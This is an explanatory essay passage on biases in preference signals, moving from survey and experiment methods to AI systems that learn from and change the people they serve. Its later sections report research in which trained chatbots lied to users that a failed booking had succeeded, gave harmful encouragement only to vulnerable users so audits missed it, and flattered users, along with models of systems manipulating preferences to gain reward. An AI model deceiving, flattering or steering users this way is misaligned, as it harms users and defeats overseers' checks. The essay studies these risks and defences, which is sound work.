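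When people can't judge blind, an experimenter can sometimes randomise the stake. A developer could ask a random half of annotators to argue for response A and the other half to argue for response B, then have everyone rate both. The difference between the groups' ratings shows how easily a stake sways them, but the midpoint is unbiased only if both roles shift ratings by the same amount. Randomly assigned stakes may also be weaker than real ones. In the lawsuit experiment, $10,000 of the settlement was worth only $1 to the participants. Some real stakes, such as having given up a safer job, can't be randomly assigned by an employer at all.

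Paying people to be accurate has not reliably reduced bias. Participants in the lawsuit experiment were biased even though they could earn a bonus for a good prediction. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes an experiment in which offering 100 euros for correctly predicting a court's ruling did not reduce bias among people playing prosecutors and defence lawyers. Kunda's review suggests one reason. In the studies it covers, motivating people to be accurate reduced bias only if they were motivated before they saw the evidence and knew a better way to reason. Paying for accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare against. An employer can reward Dana for a good estimate of how often companies fail, but not for correctly stating what she values.

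An observer could instead ask people with no stake, such as Spamann's justices. Their predictions fell between those of the two sides, but the Supreme Court never ruled on the case, so nobody knows which prediction was correct. Outsiders are most useful on questions of fact. They can tell Dana's employer whether the evidence supports her view of the risk. But they may care much less than she does about owning part of the company, so their preferences can't replace hers.

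Simply warning people has also failed. Spamann reminded some students to answer as neutral observers, but this had no detectable effect on the bias. When Babcock and colleagues told negotiators about the bias, the negotiators expected it to affect their opponents but apparently not themselves.

Asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case, a more demanding exercise, worked better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues used the same lawsuit and had some pairs of opposing participants do this before making predictions. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 for these pairs and $21,783 for the others. Of the pairs who had listed weaknesses, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest. The study had just 49 pairs, and Stark and Milyavsky note that later researchers could not reproduce the benefit with practising lawyers working on real cases,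 who may have more invested in the outcome.

In Stark and Milyavsky's experiment with 468 law students, listing weaknesses reduced the bias in predictions of what a judge would award, but not in judgements of what would be fair. So if Dana listed the drawbacks of the stock plan, she might estimate the risk more realistically and still feel that the plan was right for her. Her employer couldn't tell from that alone whether her remaining enthusiasm came from bias or from something she values.

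## Social desirability and the presence of an audience

Dana may also judge the stock plan accurately and praise it anyway because her manager is listening. Social desirability is the tendency to answer or act in ways that look good by prevailing social standards.

### Impressing others and flattering oneself

Paulhus, in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, separated two forms of this tendency in studies with 511 undergraduates. In impression management, people adjust how they describe themselves to suit an audience. In self-deception, they sincerely believe a flattering description of themselves. MHS, which publishes Paulhus's questionnaire, calls such descriptions "honest but inflated" on its *PDS French Edition* page. Paulhus also found that scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose most when answers were public rather than anonymous.

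An unsigned form would therefore let Dana admit that she distrusts the stock. It wouldn't correct the answers of a colleague who sincerely overrates her own financial judgement, because she would give the same answers with nobody watching.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) argues that sensitivity bias requires four conditions. The respondent must have someone in mind, believe that this person could at least roughly infer her answer, believe that the person prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer for giving a different one, perhaps through embarrassment, a fine or worse. That person can also be the respondent herself, in which case hiding her answer from others does not reduce the bias.

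### Which signals an audience reaches

Social desirability bias is most obvious when people answer aloud. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. In a telephone poll the day before, 44% of likely voters said they would oppose it and 11% were undecided, but 57.6% of votes were against it. For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro later telephoned 2,655 people who had voted, in 19 counties where 65.3% had opposed the amendment. Only about 30% said they had voted no.

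People also choose differently when others can see their choices. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, describe a British fruit farm that paid workers according to their output relative to their colleagues', so one person's hard work lowered everyone else's pay. Workers took this harm into account only when their colleagues could see how much they picked.

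A rating with Dana's name on it is as open to social desirability bias as a spoken answer, and she can smile at the enrolment meeting whatever she feels. Her feelings when she opens her statement alone are harder to fake, but her employer will usually learn about them only if she reports them, and that report also has an audience.

An audience has the least influence on signals that nobody can trace to a person, such as a secret ballot. It also has less influence when a decision has no moral side, as in Levitt and List's example of choosing between a stock index and a bond index. Dana's decision would be much like that one if her own employer weren't one of the options.

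### Giving when the collector can be avoided

For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent collectors to 7,668 households around Chicago on behalf of a local children's hospital and an unfamiliar charity from another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on their door the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and some flyers also had a box to tick if the household didn't want to be disturbed. A warning should lead people who like giving to try to be home and those who give because they hate refusing to avoid the door.

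Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by 9%, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23%. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, perhaps because some keen donors stayed in while reluctant ones avoided the visit. But with the box, the share of households that gave fell by 28% for the hospital (from a baseline of 7%) and by 40% for the other charity (from 5%). The fall came from gifts of $10 or less.

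Alternatively, people may have wanted to give but disliked spending time with a collector. In that case, some should have given by mail or online, but only one household did. The flyer might also have made the charities look worse, but that doesn't readily explain why only small gifts fell.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that refusing the hospital's collector felt as bad as losing about $3.80. Suppose someone gets 70 cents' worth of satisfaction from each dollar she gives, and that the discomfort of refusing shrinks steadily to zero as her gift rises to $10. Giving $10 leaves her $3 worse off than if nobody had visited, while giving nothing leaves her $3.80 worse off. She gives the $10 even though she would rather have missed the visit, and an observer might wrongly conclude that she would rather the hospital had the money. According to the estimated model, half of the real donors would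 also rather have missed the visit.

### Generosity in the laboratory

In a dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to share with a stranger. More than 60% of people usually share something, which many economists have taken as evidence of altruism or a taste for fairness. Levitt and List argue that laboratories exaggerate such motives because participants know that someone is recording what they do. They write a person's utility as

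U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v),

where a is the action, v the stakes, n the social norm against the action and s the degree of scrutiny. W is the value of the money and M is the moral cost or benefit. More scrutiny raises the moral cost of keeping everything, so people share more without caring more about the stranger.

Levitt and List cite an experiment in which 22 of 48 people (46%) gave away at least $3 of $10 under normal conditions. When the experimenter could not tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 (16%) did. Levitt and List acknowledge that other researchers' data cast doubt on this result, and that elaborate secrecy may lead participants to think the experimenter expects them to be selfish.

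List also studied sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, they supplied better cards to buyers who offered more money. At a card show, where they didn't know anyone was studying them, they did so only when the buyer could have the card's quality checked and might come back. This suggests that concern for reputation explains much of their apparent fairness, although the two settings differ in more than scrutiny.

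Participants may also try to give researchers the result they seem to want. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) measured this effect by telling some people that the researchers expected participants to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and telling others that they expected less. If these statements are stronger than any hint in the ordinary instructions, and people generally comply with them, average behaviour without such pressure lies between the two groups' averages.

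De Quidt and colleagues studied demand effects, which are changes in behavior caused by participants' beliefs about what researchers want. Across 11 tasks and about 19,000 participants, they compared groups encouraged to do more with groups encouraged to do less. The groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations under weaker wording, and by 0.6 when the researchers said "You will do us a favor" by doing more or less. In one task, participants pressed keys either for no extra pay or for a payment that depended on their score. With the stronger wording, the estimated effect of pay on effort ranged widely, from 0.23 to 1.21 standard deviations, but remained positive. De Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest.

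That answers only part of Levitt and List's criticism, because wanting to look generous is different from wanting to please a researcher. Suppose someone would give $1 in private but gives $3 when observed. If the researchers' statements move her gift by 30 cents either way, the range is $2.70 to $3.30, which excludes the $1 she would give in private.

### When a whole population misstates its views

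The economist Timur Kuran distinguishes between a person's public preference, which she conveys to others, and her private preference, which she would express without social pressure. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a definition of preference falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

If many people do this, each person's show of support adds to the pressure on everyone else. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* explains Kuran's account using thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of dissidents she must see before she will join them. Suppose ten people all privately oppose a government, and their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first person dissents, but nobody else will join just one dissident, so public support stays at 90%. If one of the people with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly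 braver and needs to see only one dissident, she joins the first. That makes two, which is enough for the next person, and so on until all ten have dissented. Public support falls from 90% to zero, although nobody's private preferences have changed.

Before that change, polling more people or comparing their slogans, rally attendance and applause would not have helped, because all of these express the public preference.

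Kuran applied this account to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. The New Republic's *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a review of Kuran's book, quotes a Hungarian who said a year after the revolution that "you can't find a Communist anywhere." Few people may ever have believed in communism, but former believers now had a reason to hide their views, so the new unanimity is not reliable evidence of private opinion either.

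### Private answers, lists and coins

The simplest fix is to remove the audience. Dana's employer could have an outside firm collect unsigned answers and report only the totals. This adds no variance, but it fails if employees don't believe their answers are anonymous. Anonymity also makes it harder to compare one person's choice with her rating, because linking them requires a code that might identify her.

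A list experiment hides each answer inside a count. Rosenfeld and colleagues used one in Mississippi:

1. They divided voters into two groups at random.
2. They read one group four items, such as having paid union dues or voted for the governor, and asked how many applied, not which ones.
3. They read the other group the same four items plus "voted yes" on the amendment.
4. They subtracted the first group's average count from the second's.

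The averages were 1.544 and 2.106. The difference, 0.562, implies that 56% voted yes and 44% voted no.

The cost of this privacy is a much noisier estimate. Blair and colleagues consider a survey of N people in which half have the sensitive trait and a direct question overstates that share by ten percentage points. With typical values for the other items, the variance of the list estimate is

(0.25 + 4 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.025) / (N − 1) = 3.35 / (N − 1).

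The 0.75 is the variance of the count of ordinary items, and the 0.025 is its covariance with the sensitive one. The direct question has a variance of 0.24 / (N − 1), about a fourteenth of the list experiment's. A list experiment would therefore need 28,000 people to match the precision of 2,000 direct answers. With 2,000 people for each method, the list experiment gives a more accurate estimate only if the direct question is biased by more than about four percentage points. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive item in one of them, roughly halves the list experiment's variance.

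Respondents can still defeat the method by leaving the sensitive item out of their count. They have the most reason to do this when none or all of the items apply, because a count of zero or five reveals every answer. Researchers try to avoid this by including items that rarely go together, such as paying union dues and giving money to a Tea Party candidate.

Randomised response uses a coin. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked voters to toss one in secret and say yes if it came up heads or if they had voted for the amendment. A yes therefore reveals little about any individual. If a share p really voted yes, the expected share of yes answers is

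P = ½ + ½p, so p = 2P − 1.

Of those who answered, 68.5% said yes, so p is 37% and the estimated no vote is 63%. Doubling P also doubles its sampling error. When p is one half, the variance is three times that of truthful direct answers, but still far less than that of the list.

| Method | Estimated share voting no | Average error across the 19 counties | People who gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
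| Direct question | 40% | −25 points | 19% |
| List experiment | 44% | −18 points | 2% |
| Randomised response | 63% | +1.5 points | 13% |
| Official result | 65% | | |

The direct figure of 40% counts only people who said they had voted yes or no.

Randomised response did best here, but people can defeat it by saying no whatever the coin shows. If the coin tells half of respondents to say yes and the rest to answer truthfully, and 20% of people have an embarrassing secret, 60% should say yes. If a tenth of all respondents say no when they should say yes, only 50% say yes and the estimated share with the secret drops to zero.

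Some people in Mississippi did not follow the instructions. On a practice question to which everyone should have said yes, about 8% said no, and 65% of those who reported their first toss said it was heads. If the extra heads came from people who never tossed the coin, the estimated no vote falls to 55%, still closer to the truth than the direct answers. "No" was also the embarrassing answer, so cautious respondents could have improved the estimate by accident. Rosenfeld and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared counties.

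A small gap between a list experiment and a direct question doesn't prove that people are being candid. Blair and colleagues compared the two methods across 30 years of research and found that the bias was typically below ten percentage points, with almost none in questions about prejudice. But in Mississippi, the same comparison would have put the bias at about four points when it was really about 25. This is an extreme case, because Rosenfeld and colleagues chose counties where they expected people to hide their votes.

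### Asking what other people would choose

An interviewer can also ask Dana what her colleagues would choose if nobody were watching, which lets her express her own doubts without admitting to them. Such guesses needn't vary more than direct answers do. If individual guesses have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their variance is 0.0625, compared with 0.25 for yes-or-no answers from an evenly divided workforce.

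The average can still be precise but wrong. Dana may describe her view of her colleagues instead of what she wants, or give the loyal answer on their behalf. If everyone hides their doubts, everyone may also overestimate how much the others like the plan. Blair and colleagues mention asking people about others, which is called projective questioning, but their comparison covers only list experiments, so it provides no evidence on whether people answer more truthfully this way.

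### Human ratings of AI output

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 directly test whether an audience changes how people rate AI output. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) offers a related framework for studying how annotators' working conditions and surrounding pressures might affect their judgements. It presents this bias as plausible and testable, but does not measure the effect of an audience.

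About 16,000 of the participants in experiments by de Quidt and colleagues came from an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, so the results are indirect evidence of how paid annotators behave. These workers changed their behaviour only slightly when told what the researchers expected, but much more when asked for a favour. An annotator who fears losing work if a supervisor dislikes her ratings has a stronger reason to oblige than they did.

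A developer could test for social desirability bias by telling a random half of annotators that a supervisor will read their ratings with their names attached, and giving the other half credible anonymity. List experiments and coin-flip methods would be less useful for training because they conceal which response each annotator preferred, but they could still show whether annotators as a group were hiding a preference.

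### What a private and public comparison establishes

People's behaviour in front of others may reflect something they value. Dana might tell her friends how much she plans to save because she wants their help in sticking to the plan. An audience can also remind people of obligations they accept but neglect when alone. Dana may also value being a loyal colleague for its own sake. Levitt and List's moral term M covers both concern for others and concern for one's own appearance, so when people give more under scrutiny, we can't tell which concern is the reason.

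Dana's employer could randomly assign employees to enrol, state a preference, rate both plans and report their feelings in private or in front of a manager. If all four signals showed 80% in favour of the stock plan in public and 50% in private, the audience would account for 30 percentage points in each. The signals' agreement in public would then be weak evidence of what employees want in private. The experiment wouldn't show whether the private answers have more authority.

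Letting people choose whether to have an audience gives more information about their preferences. An employee who wants her friends to hold her to a savings plan will seek them out, and a keen donor might stay home to meet someone collecting for a hospital. Avoidance is harder to interpret, because someone who hides from the collector may not care about the hospital, or may care but want to escape a reminder of it.

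The comparison can also miss some of the distortion. Employees who doubt that the private form is private will hold back on it too, which makes the gap too small. Self-deception affects both groups equally, so it doesn't show up in the gap. If some employees exaggerate their loyalty to impress the manager while others exaggerate their scepticism to impress their colleagues, the average may not move even though many individual answers have changed.

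## When the learning system changes the people it learns from

A manager's presence may change only what Dana says about the stock plan, but an AI system that learns from her can change what she thinks of it. Suppose her employer provides a chatbot that recommends savings plans and adapts to her choices, remarks, ratings and reactions. If it shows her articles about the company that shift her beliefs or tastes, every signal she gives afterward will reflect the shift, and the chatbot will use those signals to pick the next articles.

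This loop can turn noise into a shared distortion. Suppose Dana values the two plans equally, so v is 0, but one day she is in a hurry and rates the stock plan a point too high. In a survey, that error would average out, but the chatbot responds by showing her articles that favour the stock plan, which leave her preferring it by half a point. Her later choices, words, ratings and feelings all centre on 0.5.

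Her signals look the same whether the articles misled her about the risk or made her care about owning part of her employer. In the first case the 0.5 belongs in c, but in the second v itself has changed and her signals reflect the change correctly.

Training keeps adjusting a learning system towards whatever behaviour gets good signals. One way to get good signals is to change the people who give them, and training can produce this behaviour even if no developer wants it.

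### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal model of this loop. The usual model in reinforcement learning has a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they give each θ its own reward function. An action can now change the person as well as the world, and the same event can earn different scores depending on her state when she judges it. A system that collects feedback as it goes along maximizes

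Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the system's action and θₜ is the person's cognitive state at that moment. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks come close to this, since each click reflects the user's state when she makes it.

In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. The original Bob gives a score of −100 to being shown conspiracy theories and 10 to being left alone. The converted Bob gives a score of 100 to being shown more. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and doing nothing earns 10H.

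| Steps | Total reward for doing nothing | Total reward for constant influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert Bob and keep him converted, although he didn't want this at the start. After ten steps, his feedback would consist of one bad reaction followed by nine good ones. His clicks, ratings and comments would all agree from the second step onwards, so the only signal from before his conversion would look like an outlier.

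Carroll and colleagues argue that adding up the points assumes that the two Bobs score on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. The 800 points may therefore not be a real benefit, even if the converted Bob enjoys himself. Letting the original Bob object more strongly, to outweigh the later rewards, would not settle the matter, because the converted Bob could raise his scores in response.

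Planning only one or two steps ahead would protect Bob, but it can strengthen the incentive for other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a good reaction now but reduces trust later, so a system has a reason to avoid it only if it plans far enough ahead to account for that loss. But long horizons can also favor influence. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where a person can change once and never change back, influence is always optimal over a long enough horizon if her average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it.

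The timing of feedback matters too. If Bob rates at the end, influencing him raises the system's score even over a single step, because the converted Bob gives 100 to the step that converted him. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to ordinary RLHF, where annotators judge a response after reading it, when any flattery or authoritative tone has already affected them.

### Learning processes that a system can steer

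A system can also bias what it learns without changing anyone, by choosing which evidence to collect. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Rewards come more easily in banking, so succeeding earns her 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can earn more by asking her mother.

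Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process riggable. In an unriggable process, the reward function that the learner expects to end up with is the same whatever it does:

E[learned reward function | policy 1] = E[learned reward function | policy 2]

for any two policies. A riggable process can lead a learner to act against every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother costs one point. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she would get after asking her father. Yet if banking is the right goal, she has thrown away a point, and if medicine is, she has also thrown away a point.

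Their simulations produced a different failure when both parents would have said "doctor". If the simulated child asked neither parent, its learning rule treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. The child therefore avoided asking and pursued the banker's reward. It calculated that this was worth 4.9, but the value was −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, which either parent would have confirmed.

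Dana's chatbot could do much the same. If customers who hold employer stock are easier to please, it could earn more reward by asking about her preferences just after the share price has risen, or by never asking how she feels about risk, even though all her answers would be sincere.

Even an unriggable process can go wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward without changing the colour it will play. The chance that it is rewarded for a White win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by reversing the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A system that learned from savers could similarly swap the preferences of those who wanted the stock plan and those who wanted the fund.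 If the two groups were the same size, an auditor who compared only the totals before and after would find no change.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts the learner can't affect. The learner's actions can then reveal the right reward function but not change it. For example, if the child's parents always agree, asking either of them reveals what both think. Preference signals fail this condition whenever the system can affect the people who give them.

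### Training on simulated approval

Bob's system and the child are both assumed to find the best strategy, but real training might not find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards responses that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down.

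Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one set of conversations, a user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. Users reacted badly when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another set, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. It changed what users did and then collected ratings from people who had done it. Williams and colleagues admit that this part of their simulation is unrealistic, because every user who tried the harmful thing enjoyed it.

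In one experiment with conversations modelled on therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest gave sensible feedback. The chatbot still learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2%, whom it could recognize from descriptions of their character, while it advised everyone else properly. If an auditor read 50 random conversations, there would be a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none came from the vulnerable group. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change.

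The repairs worked only in part. Mixing in safety training data helped little, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of booking, which is harder to notice.

The experiments show that models can learn through ordinary training to exploit weaknesses in feedback when they exist. No real person took part, and the models were small even for 2024. The experiments don't measure how often real users give exploitable feedback.

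### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users encountered a milder version of the problem when an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, reached them on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts warrant. This included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

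The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Most of the evidence before the release was favourable. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users, and the users with the update seemed to like it. The main sign of trouble was that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring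 the earlier version the next day.

The favourable evidence was weaker than it looked. User tests of this kind record thumbs up and down, preferences between pairs of responses, and how much people use the model, and flattery can improve all three. The offline evaluations were also favourable, because none of those OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The testers, however, had to judge whether the model's behaviour fitted OpenAI's written principles as well as whether it felt helpful.

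OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when user tests look good. But one case can't show how often testers' unease is justified, and some of these testers were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's account also doesn't establish whether flattery changed what users believed or only how much they liked the model.

### What sycophancy does to judgement

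*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on beliefs directly in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read either a sycophantic reply that endorsed their behaviour or a critical one. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight turns. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

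| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

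Participants also preferred the sycophantic adviser, rating its responses 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they reported 6% to 9% more trust in it and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A developer who looked only at these three measures would have had reason to favour a model that made people less willing to apologize. Many participants called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", so they probably wouldn't have corrected for its influence.

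Participants trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they believed it came from an AI system than when they believed a person had written it. But sycophancy affected their judgement of the dispute by about the same amount in both cases. A response can therefore influence people even when they give it a low rating.

The experiments compared sycophancy with criticism, not with a neutral reply. (Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.) Part of the difference they measured may therefore come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* gives some support for this. Researchers had an AI system try to strengthen people's political views, try to weaken them, or talk about something other than politics. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, but there was no evidence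 that they increased it. Political views may be harder to reinforce than a person's account of a quarrel, so this doesn't refute Cheng and colleagues, but it does make it uncertain how much of the effect they found came from flattery.

This uncertainty matters less for interpreting preference signals. Whether flattery or criticism moved people, the choice between them changed people's beliefs, intentions and ratings of the adviser together. However, the experiments measured all of these soon after the advice and relied mostly on what people said they would do. The closest measure of behaviour was a message to the other person in the dispute, in which 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

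### Approval and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examine whether real users approve of conversations that may mislead them. They used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace her value judgements with the AI's, or lead her to act against her values. The severe forms were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300.

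They measured what users thought of such conversations in a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had above-average approval. So did conversations where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me".

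A shared distortion would produce this pattern. Someone who has come to believe that her colleagues are spying on her has no reason to give a low rating to the chatbot that confirmed it, while someone whose message ended a relationship may have a reason within the hour. Feedback can therefore correct an influence that leads to a visibly bad outcome and still reward one that changes how the person sees the outcome.

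However, part of the contrast follows from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognized that a user had acted against her values because she expressed regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs down. They would not have counted users who acted against their values and never noticed.

The results on value judgements are less secure. Sharma and colleagues report that approval was also well below average where users had made judgements that weren't true to their own values, but they found no clear instance of this in the larger sample of 1.5 million conversations. These findings come from different samples, so both can be true, but the approval figure may rest on few cases. The result for regretted actions is more secure because the larger sample also contained such cases.

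Nobody assigned users to these conversations at random, so the ratings can't show that distortion caused the approval. People who want a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may simply tend to give high ratings. Sharma and colleagues also mention that users may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case their approval would accurately reflect what they want.

Whatever the cause, a reward model can learn the same pattern. In another test, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering responses and sampled 32 responses to each. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes scored the disempowering ones higher, and choosing responses by its scores did not reliably avoid them.

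### How much can a chatbot move people?

This feedback loop distorts preference signals only to the extent that the system can change people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so an estimate for one model may not apply to another.

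If 80% of users favour a policy in everything they say and do, it matters little whether the figure would have been 79% without the system's influence. But a shift of 20 points could turn 40% support into a 60% majority. If direct advice on a question moves people much further than slanted remarks in passing, an observer should worry more about the advice.

An experiment on persuasion can understate the feedback loop's effect if its chatbot can't learn from users' approval which arguments work on whom. Dana's opinion of a savings plan she has just heard of may also be easier to change than a political opinion.

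### Signals from before exposure and from people without it

One protection is to record people's signals before the system can influence them. Dana's employer could collect all four signals in the week before it introduces the chatbot. If 50% of employees favour the stock plan then and 70% favour it six months later, the chatbot may have changed their preferences, but so may a good half-year for the company.

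A comparison group can separate the two explanations. The employer gives the chatbot to a random half of its employees and asks everyone again after six months. If 70% of those with the chatbot now favour the stock plan, compared with 58% of those without it, the chatbot accounts for 12 of the 20 points.

Armstrong and colleagues turn the same comparison into a rule for the learning system. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function someone will put in an envelope in an hour could write the function itself. Developers could instead tell it to maximize what that person would have written if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent would then gain nothing by tampering with the envelope, because a message it wrote itself would be no evidence of what the person would have written. In their simulations, the counterfactual version of the child learned from what its mother would say by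 default. When it already knew her answer, it acted on it without using steps to ask her.

The rule is hard to apply outside a simulation. Developers would have to define in advance whose answers count and what counts as asking, and estimate well what people would have said. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify the learning process while the system runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who want to correct a system's mistakes as they find them therefore have to give up some protection against steering.

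A comparison group has practical weaknesses too. Employees without the chatbot may hear its arguments from colleagues who have it, in which case the 12-point gap would understate the chatbot's effect. Many people have also been exposed to the influence before anyone records a baseline. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. And a group average can hide changes that cancel out, as in the chess example, or that affect only 2% of people. The employer could check for such changes by comparing each employee's later answers with her earlier ones, as well as the totals.

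Early signals can be a poor guide. Suppose developers first learn Bob's preferences after something other than the system has made him a conspiracy theorist. A system that serves those preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will convert him again if he starts to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into a life he dislikes at every step.

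Using the preferences people would have developed without the system avoids some of this, since it leaves room for them to change their minds. But it also excludes any change for the better that the system helps bring about. Some of the 12 points in Dana's company might come from employees who learned something true about the stock plan. The comparison shows how far the chatbot moved people, but the employer still has to judge whether they moved for good reasons.

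### Delayed ratings and penalties

A developer could also wait before asking for a rating. Users often give a thumbs up before they see a response's consequences, as with the simulated customers who believed they had a booking. A week later, a real customer would probably know there was no booking. The regret that Sharma and colleagues found suggests delay would help most when advice leads to an action with visible results, such as sending a message that starts an argument.

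Delaying the rating helps less when the system has changed a user's beliefs. In the political study where AI conversations weakened people's confidence, the effect persisted for up to 21 days, so a rating after three weeks could still reflect it. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs continued to express them and did not express regret. Bob's judgement is no better after ten steps than after two. The delay may even strengthen the influence if the user keeps talking to the same chatbot in the meantime.

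The remaining repair is to penalize the system for changing people. Suppose developers subtract a penalty λ from the reward for every step at which the system influences Bob. Constant influence over H steps then earns (100 − λ)H − 200, compared with 10H for doing nothing, so it pays only if

(90 − λ)H > 200.

With no penalty, influence becomes worthwhile for the system from the third step. With a penalty of 50, it becomes worthwhile from the sixth, and with a penalty of 90 or more, it never does. If the system plans far enough ahead, a moderate penalty therefore only delays the problem.

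To apply such a penalty, developers need to measure how far a person has moved from where she would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work that estimated users' preferences and how they change from their histories, but in simulations. They also consider the strictest version, which forbids any departure from a person's natural development. In most of their examples, the only policy that satisfies it is to do nothing. (That version is one of eight possible objectives they compare, none of which works in every case.)

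A penalty on the size of a shift also doesn't depend on the shift's cause. A warning from Dana's chatbot about how often single companies fail might change her preference between the plans far more than flattery would, in which case the penalty would discourage the warning more.

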